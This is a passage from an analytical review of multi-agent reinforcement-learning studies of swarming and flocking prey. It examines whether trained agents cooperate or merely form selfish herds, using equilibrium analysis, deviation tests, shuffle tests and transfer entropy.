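It is less clear why training missed the better strategy. The researchers first suggested that the fish were stuck in a Nash equilibrium. In *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Swarms*, Hahn, Phan and colleagues (2020) found that swarming is a Nash equilibrium under certain conditions, which they could create by changing the size of the area. In *Towards Ecosystem Management from Greedy Reinforcement Learning in a Predator-Prey Setting*, Ritz, Hohnstein and colleagues report a second explanation from the follow-up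 work, which is that the policies were trained with ten fish but tested in a scaled-up setting. Ritz and colleagues also trained their own predator in an arena with walls, and it had more trouble hunting prey that turned away than prey that swarmed. The advantage of fleeing therefore doesn't depend on Hahn and colleagues' scripted predator or wrapped arena.

A third possibility is that the fish had not learned very well. In *Aquarium*, Kölle, Erpelding and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the experiment with six prey that bounce off one another, training them either with separate networks or with one shared network. The separately trained prey did only slightly better than prey moving at random. The predator caught them about five times per 3,000-step episode, compared with less than once for TurnAway prey. They often steered straight at the predator, so they had failed to learn to flee rather than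 settled into an equilibrium.

The shared network did better than the separate ones but worse than TurnAway, and it made all the prey swim in the same direction. Kölle and colleagues compare this to the alignment rule in Boids and suggest that it gave the prey an advantage over the "self-centered" ones trained separately. But both kinds of prey had the same individual reward, and the shared network was trained on six times as much experience per episode. The prey could also align without noticing each other, because an action in this simulation is a compass direction, and a shared network that always output "east" would align all six perfectly.

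The comparison does not show whether swarming depends on shared learning, because Kölle and colleagues measured rewards and captures but not grouping. The agents that learned separately might have swarmed or scattered.

### How close is 19%?

Li and colleagues replaced the scripted predator with three predators that learned alongside ten prey in a square arena with wrapped edges, 2 m on a side. Whenever a predator touched a prey, the predator received +1 and the prey received −1. The researchers measured the spacing and alignment between each prey and its nearest neighbour. Spacing is the distance between the two, divided by the largest distance possible in the arena (1.41 m). Alignment is 1 if they face the same way and 0 if they face in opposite directions. Over 2,000 episodes, average spacing fell from 22% to 19% and alignment rose from 0.65 to 0.82.

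To judge these figures we need their values for prey placed at random. In a wrapped square of side L, a given neighbour lies farther than r from a prey with probability 1 − πr²/L² (as long as r is less than half of L). All N − 1 neighbours lie farther than r with probability

(1 − πr²/L²)ᴺ⁻¹.

Integrating this over r gives the average distance to the nearest neighbour. Dividing by the largest possible distance, L/√2, then gives a close approximation:

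expected spacing ≈ 0.71 / √(N − 0.25).

The size of the arena cancels out, but the number of prey does not. For alignment, Li and colleagues calculated the random value themselves, and it is 2/π, or about 0.64, for any number of prey.

| | Spacing | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 prey at random | 22.6% | 0.64 |
| 50 prey at random | 10.0% | 0.64 |
| Start of training | 22% | 0.65 |
| End of training | 19% | 0.82 |
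| Trained prey once flocks have formed | 15% | 0.96 |

The 22% and 19% come from training, so they apply to 10 prey, not to the 50 that Li and colleagues later gave the trained policy to make the flocks more visible. Among 50 prey, a spacing of 19% would be nearly twice the 10% expected by chance, which would mean that the prey avoid one another. The 15% in the last row must also come from about 10 prey, because spacing fell to that value during an episode, and 50 randomly placed prey would have started at only 10%.

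At the end of training, the prey were 16% closer together than randomly placed prey would be, averaged over whole episodes, including the first steps, when they are still scattered. Once flocks had formed, they were about a third closer. Both effects are modest. In a single frame, ten randomly placed prey would have a spacing of 19% or less about one time in six, so telling trained prey from scattered ones requires averaging over many frames.

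Alignment changed far more. Training raised it halfway from the random value to perfect agreement, and in established flocks it was nine-tenths of the way to perfect agreement. "Moving in parallel" therefore describes Li and colleagues' prey better than "huddling" does.

### Flight may be enough

Random placement does not account for the predators. Li and colleagues ran no flee-only agents, but a rough calculation suggests what such agents might do. Suppose two predators are level with each other, 1 m apart, in the same 2 m arena. The points equally far from both form two straight lines, each 2 m long. If ten prey ran to these lines and stopped at random points along them, they would on average be 0.2 m from their nearest neighbour, even if they could not detect each other. This is a spacing of 14%, slightly closer than in the flocks of trained prey.

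Li and colleagues used three predators that kept moving, and prey in flight may never reach the midlines, so the calculation shows only that flight could account for all of the closeness. Training flee-only agents against the same predators would show whether it does.

Li and colleagues similarly suggest that flocking is largely "passive space extrusion and polarization induced by predators", meaning that predators squeeze the prey into the remaining space and turn them in the same direction. On this account, the prey are neither cooperating nor using one another as cover.

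In the experiments by Olson, Knoester and Adami, prey that could outrun the predators never evolved swarms, because they didn't need cover. But when Li and colleagues made the prey faster than the predators, spacing fell further, to about 17%. This result fits well with the idea that the prey gather because they head for the same safe places, since faster prey need less cover but reach those places sooner.

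Li and colleagues also trained prey without predators, and both measures stayed at their random values. This confirms that the predators are necessary, but it is a poor test of anything else. Without predators, the reward contains only a small penalty for accelerating and turning, so the best policy is to do nothing, which leaves the prey with their random starting positions and headings. In a different test, shortening the prey's sight to a third of the arena's size weakened the flocking, to a spacing of 20.5% and an alignment of 0.75. But short-sighted prey lose sight of predators as well as of one another, so this result is also compatible with fleeing alone.

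In a 2026 follow-up, Mi and colleagues, including all three earlier researchers, examined the trained policy. They placed an invisible test prey at every point of the arena and recorded how the network would steer it. The steering changed abruptly at the midline between predators, where prey on either side must turn in opposite directions to escape. The trained prey settled about half as far from that line as agents following three standard flocking models, and they returned to it within 30 seconds after the predators had moved and stopped.

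Mi and colleagues then retrained the prey without some of their inputs. Prey that could not sense their neighbours' headings still lined up. Their network has no memory, so they could not have worked out the headings from successive positions. Their alignment therefore cannot come from copying a neighbour's direction. Prey retrained without relative positions showed no collective behaviour, and Mi and colleagues conclude that position is the critical input. But if the predators' positions were also removed, this result does not separate flight from attraction, because the prey could not have fled from predators they could not locate.

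Without predators, the trained prey still faced the same way but stopped moving closer together. This suggests that predators cause the gathering part of flocking, while something in the shared policy causes the alignment.

In walled arenas with a penalty for touching the walls, the prey in both studies swirl in a circle, which looks highly organised. Mi and colleagues traced the swirling to the walls. They gave every prey its own position as the supposed position of the nearest predator, which left it with no direction to flee in, and the prey kept swirling steadily. Circling is a natural solution for prey that keep moving and need to stay off the walls.

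### Who put the clustering in?

Li and colleagues chose their reward to avoid a weakness they saw in earlier work, where researchers had built the clustering in by hand. The clearest example is *Learning to flock through reinforcement* (Durve, Peruani and Celani, 2019), which simulates agents without a predator. An agent receives a penalty of 1 at each step on which it has fewer neighbours within range than on the step before, and it senses only the difference between its own heading and its neighbours' average heading. Groups of agents that learned separately all came to turn towards the average heading. In the version with the finest control over turning, they avoided losing neighbours about 97% of the time.

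This is a real finding about alignment, because the cost does not include direction. An agent trained to keep its neighbours does best by steering with them, and it can learn to do so without sharing a policy. But the experiment assumes the goal of staying together. Durve and colleagues acknowledge this, and ask whether agents rewarded for a lower risk of predation would also learn to align. The same limit applies to the work of Brambati and colleagues, who penalised agents for straying too far from their neighbours, and to that of Monter and colleagues.

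Li and colleagues extend the objection to simulations that reward agents only for surviving but use a predator designed in a way that gives grouped agents an advantage. This includes Olson and colleagues' formula for capture and Hahn and colleagues' predator. Hahn and colleagues write that they built their model to facilitate swarming and that the predator's distractibility is essential to it.

How much the predator's rule matters depends on the claim. Hahn and colleagues' experiment cannot show that flocking emerges from the will to survive alone, because the fish might have behaved differently if the predator had always chased the nearest one. The experiment is more useful for testing whether the fish cooperate. Through the predator's rule, the designer deliberately gave each fish a selfish reason to stay near others. That reason is easy to include in the baseline, because comparison agents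 that face the same predator will have it too.

The objection largely doesn't apply to Li and colleagues' experiment, but other design choices may still shape the result. The arena wraps around, the prey can see all of it, and all the prey run the same network, which takes each prey's own heading as an input. Because the experiment has no written-in advantage, it is also harder to explain why the flocks stay together.

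Sunehag, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Agents acquire Flocking and Symbiotic Behaviour in Simulated Ecosystems*, also set out to avoid the problem by using no special rewards, actions or dynamics that would directly encourage coordination. Their ecosystems contained prey, a mid-level predator that hunts the prey, and an apex predator. The agents learned independently, in a physics simulation with tens of agents and on a grid with up to thousands. The researchers report substantial coordination both within and between species.

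A food chain gives agents many selfish reasons to be close. Mid-level predators have to both find food and avoid being eaten, so two of them may meet at a place that suits both purposes. A partnership between species can also be selfish on both sides. If mid-level predators kept away from apex predators, prey could find safety near an apex predator, and their presence might lure mid-level predators for it to eat. A baseline needs comparison agents at every level of the chain, since replacing only the prey would leave the predators' behaviour unexplained.

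### Company as a source of information

Agents can gather for selfish reasons even when nothing is hunting them. In *Foraging Swarms using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Ritz and colleagues (2020) trained agents to follow a moving target that they could see only some of the time. The agents had no incentive to help one another, but they learned to form swarms and orient themselves by their neighbours, so they could find the target even when most of them couldn't see it.

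*Emergent aggregation from collective foraging* shows in more detail how this can happen. Its searchers cannot see the targets, only whether there is another agent ahead and whether that agent has found a target within the last few steps. When agents could see only a short way, they searched as if they were alone and were scattered roughly at random. Once they could see about six steps ahead, under one typical group of settings, they instead wandered, turning in a random direction at most steps, until a successful agent came into view, and then dashed towards it. Clusters appeared at the same visual range. The paper measures clustering by dividing the average distance to the nearest neighbour by its value for random points. The 22.6% allows the same comparison for Li and colleagues' prey.

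The agents learned independently, so this clustering passes the test of separate training. The paper calls one of its conditions "cooperative", meaning that a target collected by one agent remains available to the others. In the "competitive" condition, a collected target is temporarily unavailable to everyone, and the agents still clustered, but only when they could see farther. No agent in either condition acts for another's benefit, since a successful agent reveals the target's position simply by being visible.

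The reason for gathering, and so the right comparison, differs from one experiment to the next.

| Experiment | What makes company pay | What comparison agents need |
|---|---|---|
| Durve and colleagues | A cost for losing neighbours | The same cost; survival plays no part |
| Hahn and colleagues, predator | A predator that picks at random among nearby fish | The same predator |
| Li and colleagues | Nothing written in; perhaps the habits of the trained predators | The trained predators, frozen |
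| Hahn and colleagues, foraging | Neighbours help to locate the target | The target and the same limited view |
| *Emergent aggregation from collective foraging* | Successful neighbours reveal targets | The targets, with neighbours' success hidden |

### Changing the predator, and letting the reward evolve

In *Boids of a Feather Flock Together*, van Haren, Hoogen and Pattavina (2026) varied only the predator's rule for choosing what to attack. Their prey combine Reynolds's three flocking rules with three ways of escaping. Simulated evolution set the strength of each of these six tendencies separately for predators that attacked the nearest prey, a random one, the one farthest from the centre of the group, or the centre itself.

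Predators that aimed at the centre caught almost nothing, because there is usually no prey at that exact point, and the prey evolved to dodge individually. Under the other three targeting rules, the prey mostly stayed in formation. Predators that attacked the nearest prey, as Hamilton's lion does, were the most dangerous, and evolution raised survival against them from under 50% to about 60%. In three of the five trials, the best prey did this by cruising straight ahead in an evenly spaced grid and ignoring the predator, which ate them one at a time until the simulation ended.

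That grid should not be counted as a flock that evolved for safety, because every simulation began with the prey in the same positions and facing the same way, so prey that did nothing stayed perfectly aligned. The even spacing helped because a predator could eat several prey at once if they were close together.

Van Haren and colleagues scored each set of tendencies by how many of the 100 prey survived, so evolution favoured group survival rather than individual survival. The prey ended up keeping their distance from each other, a reminder that cooperation can make a group less dense. Selfish prey might have done the same here, though, since a neighbour offers no cover against a predator that swallows both. A second version of the experiment, with each prey scored on its own survival, would be needed to show whether selfish and cooperative prey behave differently.

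Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, answer the complaint about hand-built rewards most directly, by letting evolution decide whether agents should like company. Each prey is born with its own untrained network and learns during its lifetime from a reward with four parts: eating, moving, seeing other prey and seeing predators. It inherits the weight of each part from its parent, with small random changes, and a weight can be positive or negative. Prey reproduce if they eat enough, and they die of starvation, old age or predation.

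In most of the five runs under standard conditions, the weight for seeing other prey became positive, so the prey evolved to find company rewarding. When the predators had larger mouths and caught prey more easily, both the liking for company and the fear of predators grew stronger. These rewards evolved instead of being written by hand, so the results are better evidence that predation makes grouping worthwhile for prey that learn separately. The benefit may not be purely selfish, though, because parents and offspring have similar weights, and kin selection could also favour grouping if relatives tend to stay near one another.

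Prey could also do well alone. In one run that Kanagawa and Doya examined closely, the prey split into two lineages about halfway through. One lived in larger groups, while the other had evolved to dislike company, was more often alone and turned away from predators more sharply, much as TurnAway fish do. The solitary lineage began to outnumber the social one between eight and nine million steps into the run, but both were still present. Because the two lineages shared an arena, a food supply and the same predators, the rate at which predators killed members of each would be a good measure of how much living in groups helped.

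## Testing whether one agent would gain by leaving the group

The comparisons so far have been between whole groups of agents, but the deviation test changes a single agent. The experimenter freezes the policies of a trained group, gives one member a different policy and checks whether that member survives longer. If no member could gain from any such change, the group's policies form a Nash equilibrium, and self-interest is enough to keep the group together.

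What an agent could gain by deviating is

gain = max V(π′, others) − V(π, others),

where V is the agent's average survival time, π is its present policy, and the maximum runs over every policy π′ it could switch to. The experimenter can try written policies, such as TurnAway, or train a new one. Training works because frozen neighbours have stopped learning and are simply part of the surroundings. As Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, point out for two-player games, ordinary reinforcement learning can then search for the best response, which is the policy that does best against the others as they are.

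The experimenter should hold the neighbours' policies fixed but still let the neighbours react when an agent leaves. If they only replay their movements from a recorded run, they cannot follow the agent, close the gap it leaves or retaliate, so the test would give the wrong payoff for leaving.

### Ten fish and two policies

In a 2020 study, Hahn and colleagues ran this test on the swarm from their earlier work, with ten fish in the same 40 by 40 arena and the same predator. They tried every mixture of trained fish, which swarm, and TurnAway fish, which only flee. For each mixture, they ran ten episodes of 100,000 steps with each of ten random seeds and averaged how many steps a fish lived before the predator caught it. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

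| Fleeing | Swarming | Life of a fleeing fish | Life of a swarming fish | Average of all ten | Who would gain by switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – | 517 | 517 | Nobody |
| 1 | 9 | 415 | 561 | 546 | Fleeing fish (+102) |
| 2 | 8 | 476 | 590 | 567 | Fleeing fish (+85) |
| 3 | 7 | 530 | 611 | 587 | Fleeing fish (+60) |
| 4 | 6 | 576 | 612 | 598 | Fleeing (+35) or swarming fish (+8) |
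| 5 | 5 | 620 | 619 | 620 | Swarming fish (+23) |
| 6 | 4 | 642 | 614 | 631 | Swarming fish (+5) |
| 7 | 3 | 619 | 610 | 616 | Nobody |
| 8 | 2 | 575 | 598 | 580 | Fleeing fish (+35) |
| 9 | 1 | 412 | 582 | 429 | Fleeing fish (+186) |
| 10 | 0 | 183 | – | 183 | Fleeing fish (+399) |

When all ten fish swarm, each lives 517 steps on average. A lone deserter lives only 415, because it ends up in open space, where it is easy prey. The full swarm is therefore an equilibrium, at least when TurnAway is the only alternative. But the ten live longer, 631 steps on average, when six flee and four swarm, so the full swarm does about 18% worse than the best mixture. Hahn and colleagues note that their training method could never produce that mixture, because it copies one network to every fish.

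They also found a second equilibrium, with seven fish fleeing and three swarming, where no fish would live longer by switching alone. A fleeing fish lives 619 steps, but if it switched, it would be one of four swarming fish, which live 614. A swarming fish lives 610 steps, but if it switched, it would be one of eight fleeing fish, which live 575.

This second equilibrium depends on a difference of 5 steps, and Hahn and colleagues give no margins of error. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey of methods that estimate payoffs by simulation, stresses that such payoffs are approximations. If the standard deviation of lifetimes is about equal to their mean, runs of this length would give the difference a standard error of about 3 steps, so the difference could be due to chance. If the true order were reversed, the equilibrium would move to six fleeing and four swarming, which is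 also the best mixture.

The last column shows that the outcome depends on where a group starts. With up to three fish fleeing, each of them would gain by rejoining, so the group returns to a full swarm. With five or more fleeing, fish switching one at a time end up with seven fleeing and three swarming. With four, either outcome is possible. *Mean Field Games Flock! The Reinforcement Learning Way* (2021) reports something similar for a learned flocking model in which any of four directions of travel was an equilibrium. The flock settled on one at random unless its initial velocities were biased towards a particular direction.

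Testing one agent at a time misses cases where several would gain by leaving together. If three fish left the full swarm at the same time, each would live 530 steps, 13 more than before, but any one of them would then do better by going back. If five left at the same time, each would live 620 steps and have no reason to return.

### A different arena, a different answer

Hahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in two other arenas. In an 80 by 80 arena, ten fleeing fish clearly outlived ten swarming ones. In a 20 by 20 arena, they found an equilibrium at four fleeing fish and six swarming ones. Whether a swarm is stable therefore depends on the arena as well as the policy, so the result of a deviation test in one arena can't be assumed to hold in another.

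Part of the change may come from how the network's inputs are scaled rather than from the extra space. The swarming fish had trained only in the 40 by 40 arena, and their network receives distances divided by the arena's width. A predator 10 units away gives an input of 0.25 in the training arena but 0.125 in the large one, where the fish respond as if it were 5 units away. Retraining the fish in each arena would make the comparison fairer.

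### Is the swarm a form of mutual defection?

A fish that leaves the full swarm alone loses 102 steps of survival, while each of the nine that remain lives 44 steps longer, a combined gain of 396. A fish rewarded only for its own survival therefore stays, which makes staying the selfish choice. A team reward would favour the first departure because it raises the group's total by 294 steps.

This is the sense in which Hahn and colleagues compared swarming to mutual betrayal in the prisoner's dilemma. Their 2020 study adds the idea of "social pressure", in which a large swarm makes life outside it more dangerous and so pushes fish to join, even if everyone would live longer under another arrangement. Other models also produce groups that are stable for selfish reasons. In *Foraging Swarms as Nash Equilibria of Dynamic Games*, Özgüler and Yıldız proved that a swarm can be the only equilibrium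 for agents that move along a line and each minimise their own effort. *Chemotactic aggregation as cue-mediated adaptation toward Nash equilibrium* (2026) notes that the equilibrium in its model generally differs from what would be best for the population.

Even so, Hahn and colleagues leave open whether swarming counts as defection, because it clearly requires some coordination. They refer to the definition in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), which treats cooperation and defection as properties of whole policies instead of single moves. In one of that paper's games, two agents gather apples and can knock each other out of play with a beam, and a policy that uses the beam often counts as defection.

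The payoffs are more informative than the need for coordination, since agents can coordinate on something that leaves them all worse off. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) extended the definition of a social dilemma to groups of any size. A social dilemma must meet the first two conditions below and at least one of the other two.

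| Condition | If swarming is cooperation | If fleeing is cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| All cooperating is better than all defecting | 517 against 183: holds | 183 against 517: fails |
| All cooperating is better than being the only cooperator | 517 against 582: fails | 183 against 415: fails |
| Fear: defecting is better if all the others defect | 183 against 582: fails | 517 against 415: holds |
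| Greed: defecting is better if all the others cooperate | 415 against 517: fails | 582 against 183: holds |

On these figures, the ten-fish game is not a social dilemma under either reading. The comparison with mutual betrayal fails only because ten fleeing fish live just 183 steps. If they lived more than 517 steps and nothing else changed, fleeing would meet all the conditions for cooperation, and the full swarm would be mutual defection. If they lived more than 582 steps, greed would disappear and only fear would remain. Fleeing together would then also be an equilibrium, and the fish would swarm only because none could safely leave first.

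The 80 by 80 arena comes closer to the original comparison, because agents do better there when all of them flee than when all of them swarm. Hahn and colleagues conclude only that swarming can be a social dilemma in some settings, and their figures support that.

### Why ten fleeing fish did so badly

The 183 steps are surprising because fleeing gave the longest survival of all the policies in the 2019 study. That study used up to 100 fish at once and returned each caught fish to a random position, whereas the 2020 test used ten fish and returned each caught one to the densest part of the group. In *Wegfindung, Entscheidungsfindung und Verhaltensanalyse in Multiagentensystemen*, a doctoral thesis covering both studies, Hahn (2022) explains that fish reappearing in open water might have disturbed the swarm.

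Crowding alone does not easily explain the reversal. Fleeing together did better than swarming together when 100 fish shared the smaller arena, with 16 square units of space each. It did worse in the ten-fish test, where each fish had 160, and better again in the large arena, where each had 640. If crowding were the cause, extra space would have to first hurt fleeing fish relative to swarming fish and then help them.

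The rule for reappearing may explain more. TurnAway fish that start from the same spot flee in the same direction, so they stay bunched. A predator that reaches the bunch can catch several in quick succession, and each one reappears in the bunch, possibly within the predator's reach. The payoffs give this account some support. When a swarming fish replaces one of the ten fleeing fish, the lives of the other nine rise from 183 to 412 steps, although the number of fish is the same. One fish is unlikely to provide that much extra cover, so ten identical fleeing fish are probably a special case. A bunch has more room to get away in a larger arena, which would fit the better result there.

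The rule also affects the other payoffs. A deserter begins each new life in the middle of the swarm, which protects it for a while. Swarming fish benefit too, since they never have to cross open water to rejoin the group. So the 102-step penalty for deserting could be larger or smaller if fish reappeared at random. The most useful missing run would be ten fleeing fish in the 40 by 40 arena with random reappearance. It would be even better to let a group form, follow one fish until the predator catches it, and then start again. No caught fish would reappear, and the measurement would match training, where an episode ended when the learner was caught.

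### When the test finds no gain

Hahn and colleagues gave the deserter only one alternative. A fish might do better by staying in the swarm and keeping other fish between itself and the predator, in which case the equilibrium would not hold. *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2021) constructs a game in which the equilibrium among a short list of strategies is the least stable combination of those strategies once players can use others.

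Training a best response removes the restriction to listed strategies, but training may not find the best strategy, so the learner's gain is only a lower bound on what a deserter could gain with perfect play. Timbers and colleagues measured this shortfall in poker, using opponents for which they knew the perfect response. Against a player that always calls, their learned response won 69% of the most that could be won, while a method built on a hand-written poker rule won 99%. Against a player that acts at random, the learned response won 99% and the hand-written method 65%. A swarm experiment should likewise test both learned and hand-written deviations and report the larger gain.

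*Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (2026) applied the learned version to a large population. The researchers froze the trained agents and retrained one, picked at random, from scratch. They did this separately for three agents. In some settings the retrained agents gained up to 20% even though the population's policies had stopped changing, so a population with stable policies is not necessarily at an equilibrium.

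Before relying on a learner's failure to gain by leaving the group, the experimenter can check that it is able to find a gain where one exists. The payoffs for the ten fish allow this check. A swarming fish among nine TurnAway fish lives 582 steps, so a new learner placed among nine frozen TurnAway fish should learn to live at least that long. If it reaches only 300, its failure to improve on 517 steps in the full swarm is weak evidence that leaving brings no gain.

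### Cooperation can be stable too

A swarm that passes the deviation test may still be cooperating, because reciprocal cooperation can also be an equilibrium. Suppose the two prisoners play their game over and over, and each stays silent until the other betrays, then betrays in every later round. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, a prisoner that always stays silent has a total penalty of

1 / (1 − γ) = 20.

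A prisoner that betrays at once pays nothing in the first round and 2 in every round after that, for a total of

2γ / (1 − γ) = 38.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a deviation test would find no gain from betrayal even though both prisoners are cooperating. The threat of retaliation keeps either prisoner from gaining by betraying the other, as long as the discount factor γ is at least 0.5.

Learning agents can arrive at such arrangements without anyone programming them in. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let self-interested learning algorithms set prices in a simulated market. The algorithms came to charge more than competition would allow, without communicating. If one of them cut its price, the others punished it for a limited time and then gradually returned to cooperation. (The algorithms cooperated with one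 another, at their customers' expense.)

In a swarm, an experimenter can look for reciprocity by repeating the deviation test with the neighbours' memory erased at every step. If an agent gains by leaving only when its neighbours cannot remember that it left, retaliation was probably holding the group together. If it never gains by leaving, its loss has a more immediate cause, such as exposure to the predator. Erasing memory might also make the neighbours worse at ordinary swimming, so the experimenter needs to check how well they survive.

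Sometimes the agents' inputs make the second run unnecessary. Hahn and colleagues' fish have no memory, and they receive their nearest neighbours' positions and headings in order of distance, with nothing to identify individuals. They cannot treat a fish that deserted earlier differently from one that stayed, so this kind of reciprocity cannot explain their swarm.

### An agent that gives something up

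A trained agent seems most cooperative when it does not make a deviation that would clearly lengthen its life. An agent that had fully learned to serve its own survival would make that deviation. But the trained agent's restraint counts as cooperation only if it benefits others, and the payoffs for the ten fish show that this isn't guaranteed.

With six fish fleeing and four swarming, a swarming fish would gain 5 steps by fleeing, but the other nine would lose 150 steps in total. A fish that stayed would give up a small gain to spare the others a large loss, and would preserve the best mixture. With five fleeing and five swarming, a swarming fish would gain 23 steps by fleeing, and the others would gain 90. A fish that stayed in that case would help nobody, and the natural explanation would be that it had made a mistake.

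Even when an agent's restraint helps others, it may only mean that the agent has not learned to do better for itself. Hughes and colleagues explain that agents have to discover defection by trying it, and that they do it badly at first. If they lose more in that early phase than they would eventually gain, they may never switch to defecting. A selfish agent could therefore look considerate for years of simulated time.

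To separate the two explanations, the experimenter can give the agent the more profitable policy and then resume its original training. If the agent keeps that policy, it had failed to find it before. If training repeatedly returns the agent to the behaviour that shortens its survival, across many random seeds, something in the training is probably rewarding restraint. The experimenter can then check whose gains counted in the training.

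Hughes and colleagues deliberately trained agents on a reward that differed from their own payoff. In one of their games, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean up waste, and each agent would collect more by letting others do it. Some agents received a penalty whenever they were doing better than the rest, and groups of these agents sustained more cleaning. An agent that stopped cleaning might gain nothing in training reward, because the penalty would cancel the extra apples. Counting only apples would show how much the agents gave up by cleaning. A deviation test on a swarm should therefore compare survival times even when the agents trained on something else.

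Repeating the test at several stages of training also helps show whether the agents are still learning. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), a learner trained to exploit a program that plays Liar's Poker won about 1 unit per round against an early version of the program but only about 0.25 against later ones. If the gain that a swarm's members pass up shrinks similarly as they train, they were still learning. If it stays the same long after their other behaviour has stopped changing, poor learning becomes a less likely explanation, though an agent can also be stuck.

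## Testing for coordination beyond clustering

The deviation test measures what an agent would gain by leaving, but not whether the agents respond to one another. Responding to one another would not be enough to distinguish them from a selfish herd, because an agent that heads for its nearest neighbour also changes course whenever that neighbour moves. Experimenters therefore need to run each test on selfish comparison agents as well as on the trained swarm, and count only a difference between the two as coordination that the selfish herd does not predict.

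### The shuffle test

The easiest test needs only recorded tracks. The experimenter freezes the prey's policy, turns off captures, and runs the simulation many times. In every run the predator follows the same recorded path, but each prey's starting position is drawn independently. The experimenter then assembles artificial groups by taking each prey from a different run. The members of an artificial group all faced the same predator in the same place at the same time, but they never interacted. If real groups are no more aligned than artificial ones, the predator is enough to explain their alignment.

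In this invented example, ten trained prey swim through 40 runs. The experimenter measures the alignment of every pair, on the scale where 1 means facing the same way and random headings average 0.64. The real groups average 0.81. For one shuffle, the program deals the 40 tracks of prey 1 at random among 40 artificial groups, does the same for prey 2 and so on, and averages the alignment over those groups. It always matches time steps, so step 100 of one track goes with step 100 of the others. After 999 shuffles, the shuffled values average 0.74, and six of them are 0.81 or higher. The p-value is

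p = (b + 1) / (m + 1) = (6 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.007,

where m is the number of shuffles and b is the number that did at least as well as the real data. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why the simpler b/m is wrong. If no shuffle had reached 0.81, b/m would give a p-value of zero, which no finite number of shuffles can justify. The error matters most when there are few shuffles. With 20 of them and a 5% threshold, b/m gives a false positive 9.5% of the time.

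Random headings would score 0.64, so the predator and anything else the runs have in common account for 0.10 of the alignment, and the prey's responses to one another account for 0.07. Suppose selfish comparison agents score 0.79 in real groups and 0.74 in artificial ones. The selfish agents' responses to one another then add 0.05, which leaves 0.02 of the trained swarm's 0.07 unexplained. The p-value of 0.007 does not apply to that remainder, which needs its own test across many training seeds.

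### Why the predator's path must be the same

Suppose a predator comes from the west in half the runs and from the east in the other half. The prey cannot see one another, and each flees directly away from the predator with probability 0.9 and toward it otherwise. Two prey in the same run then face the same way with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If the program mixes all the runs, two prey in an artificial group face the same way with probability 0.50. The experimenter would compare the two numbers and wrongly conclude that the prey coordinate. If the program recombines only runs in which the predator came from the same side, the probability in the artificial groups is also 0.82 and the difference disappears.

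Selecting ordinary runs in which the predator took a similar path is a poor substitute for replaying one path. A predator that chases prey moves according to where they all are, so choosing runs by its path also selects for particular arrangements of prey. In a replay, however, the predator no longer reacts to the prey, so the chase may be less convincing.

The shuffle test also controls for a shared policy that favours one compass direction, because the prey in artificial groups favour it too. This works only if all the tracks come from the same trained network. Solid bodies are harder to control for, because recombined tracks can pass through one another, which real prey can't do. Comparison agents with the same bodies show how much of the difference between real and artificial groups comes from avoiding collisions.

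A common shortcut for testing whether one agent influences another is to shuffle one agent's actions in time, which needs no extra runs. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Papadopoulos and Psannis, 2026) tested this method on pairs of simple learners taken from separate runs, which could not have influenced each other. At a 5% threshold, the test should have reported influence in about 5% of the 2,000 pairs. It reported influence in 100% of them in one game and 99.95% in another. All the learners explored less as training went on, and a trend in both series was enough to make one appear to predict the other.

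Shuffling only within short blocks of training time lowered the rates to 5.25% and 5.50%, but the rate was still 9.80% in one of the games when it had four learners. Freezing the policies removes trends due to learning, but prey that start scattered and then gather still produce a trend within each run. Recombining runs at matching time steps avoids this problem because the artificial groups contain the same trend.

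### Who influences whom, and when

The shuffle test can reveal that prey respond to one another, but not who responds to whom. Transfer entropy measures how much one agent's past movements help to predict another's next move. Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, introduced it and recommended taking a known common cause into account where possible. For prey X and Y and a predator Z, the version that does so is

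T(Y → X | Z) = average of log₂ [ p(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, yₜ, zₜ) / p(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, zₜ) ].

The numerator is the probability of X's next move given the recent moves of X, Y and the predator, and the denominator is the same probability without Y's moves. If Y's moves don't help predict X's next move, the two are equal and the transfer entropy is zero.

Suppose Y turns left or right at random at each step, and X copies the turn one step later nine times out of ten. X's next turn has one bit of uncertainty if we don't know Y's last turn. Knowing it reduces the uncertainty to 0.47 bits, so the transfer entropy from Y to X is 0.53 bits.

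A predator can produce the same appearance of influence. If the predator swerves at random, and Y reacts after one step and X after two, Y's turns predict X's turns perfectly even if the two prey can't see each other. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) describes this as the common driver effect, in which information seems to flow from whichever process reacts sooner to the one that reacts later. Including only the predator's current move in the calculation would not remove the effect, because X is reacting to the previous move. The calculation has to include the predator's moves as far back as the slowest prey's reaction delay.

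Making this estimate takes a lot of data. If each prey can turn left, turn right or go straight, and the predator can be in any of eight directions, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 8 = 216 combinations to count. Including one earlier predator direction raises the total to 1,728. Having few observations of each combination pushes the estimate above zero by chance, so the experimenter should compare it with the estimate for pairs made up of prey from separate runs.

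Prey that follow Hamilton's nearest-neighbour rule would show positive transfer entropy, as would the selfish prey in Olson and colleagues' simulations, so a positive value is not evidence against a selfish herd. One prey might copy its neighbour's turns because it would otherwise lose cover, while another copies them to keep shielding the neighbour. If the two make the same moves, they have the same transfer entropy, because the calculation uses only the moves and not why training produced them.

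### Asking the network directly

Experimenters who have the trained networks can measure influence without inferring it from tracks. They can hold everything one agent senses constant, including the predator, change only what a neighbour did, and see how the agent's choice of action changes. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, defined the influence of agent k on the others as

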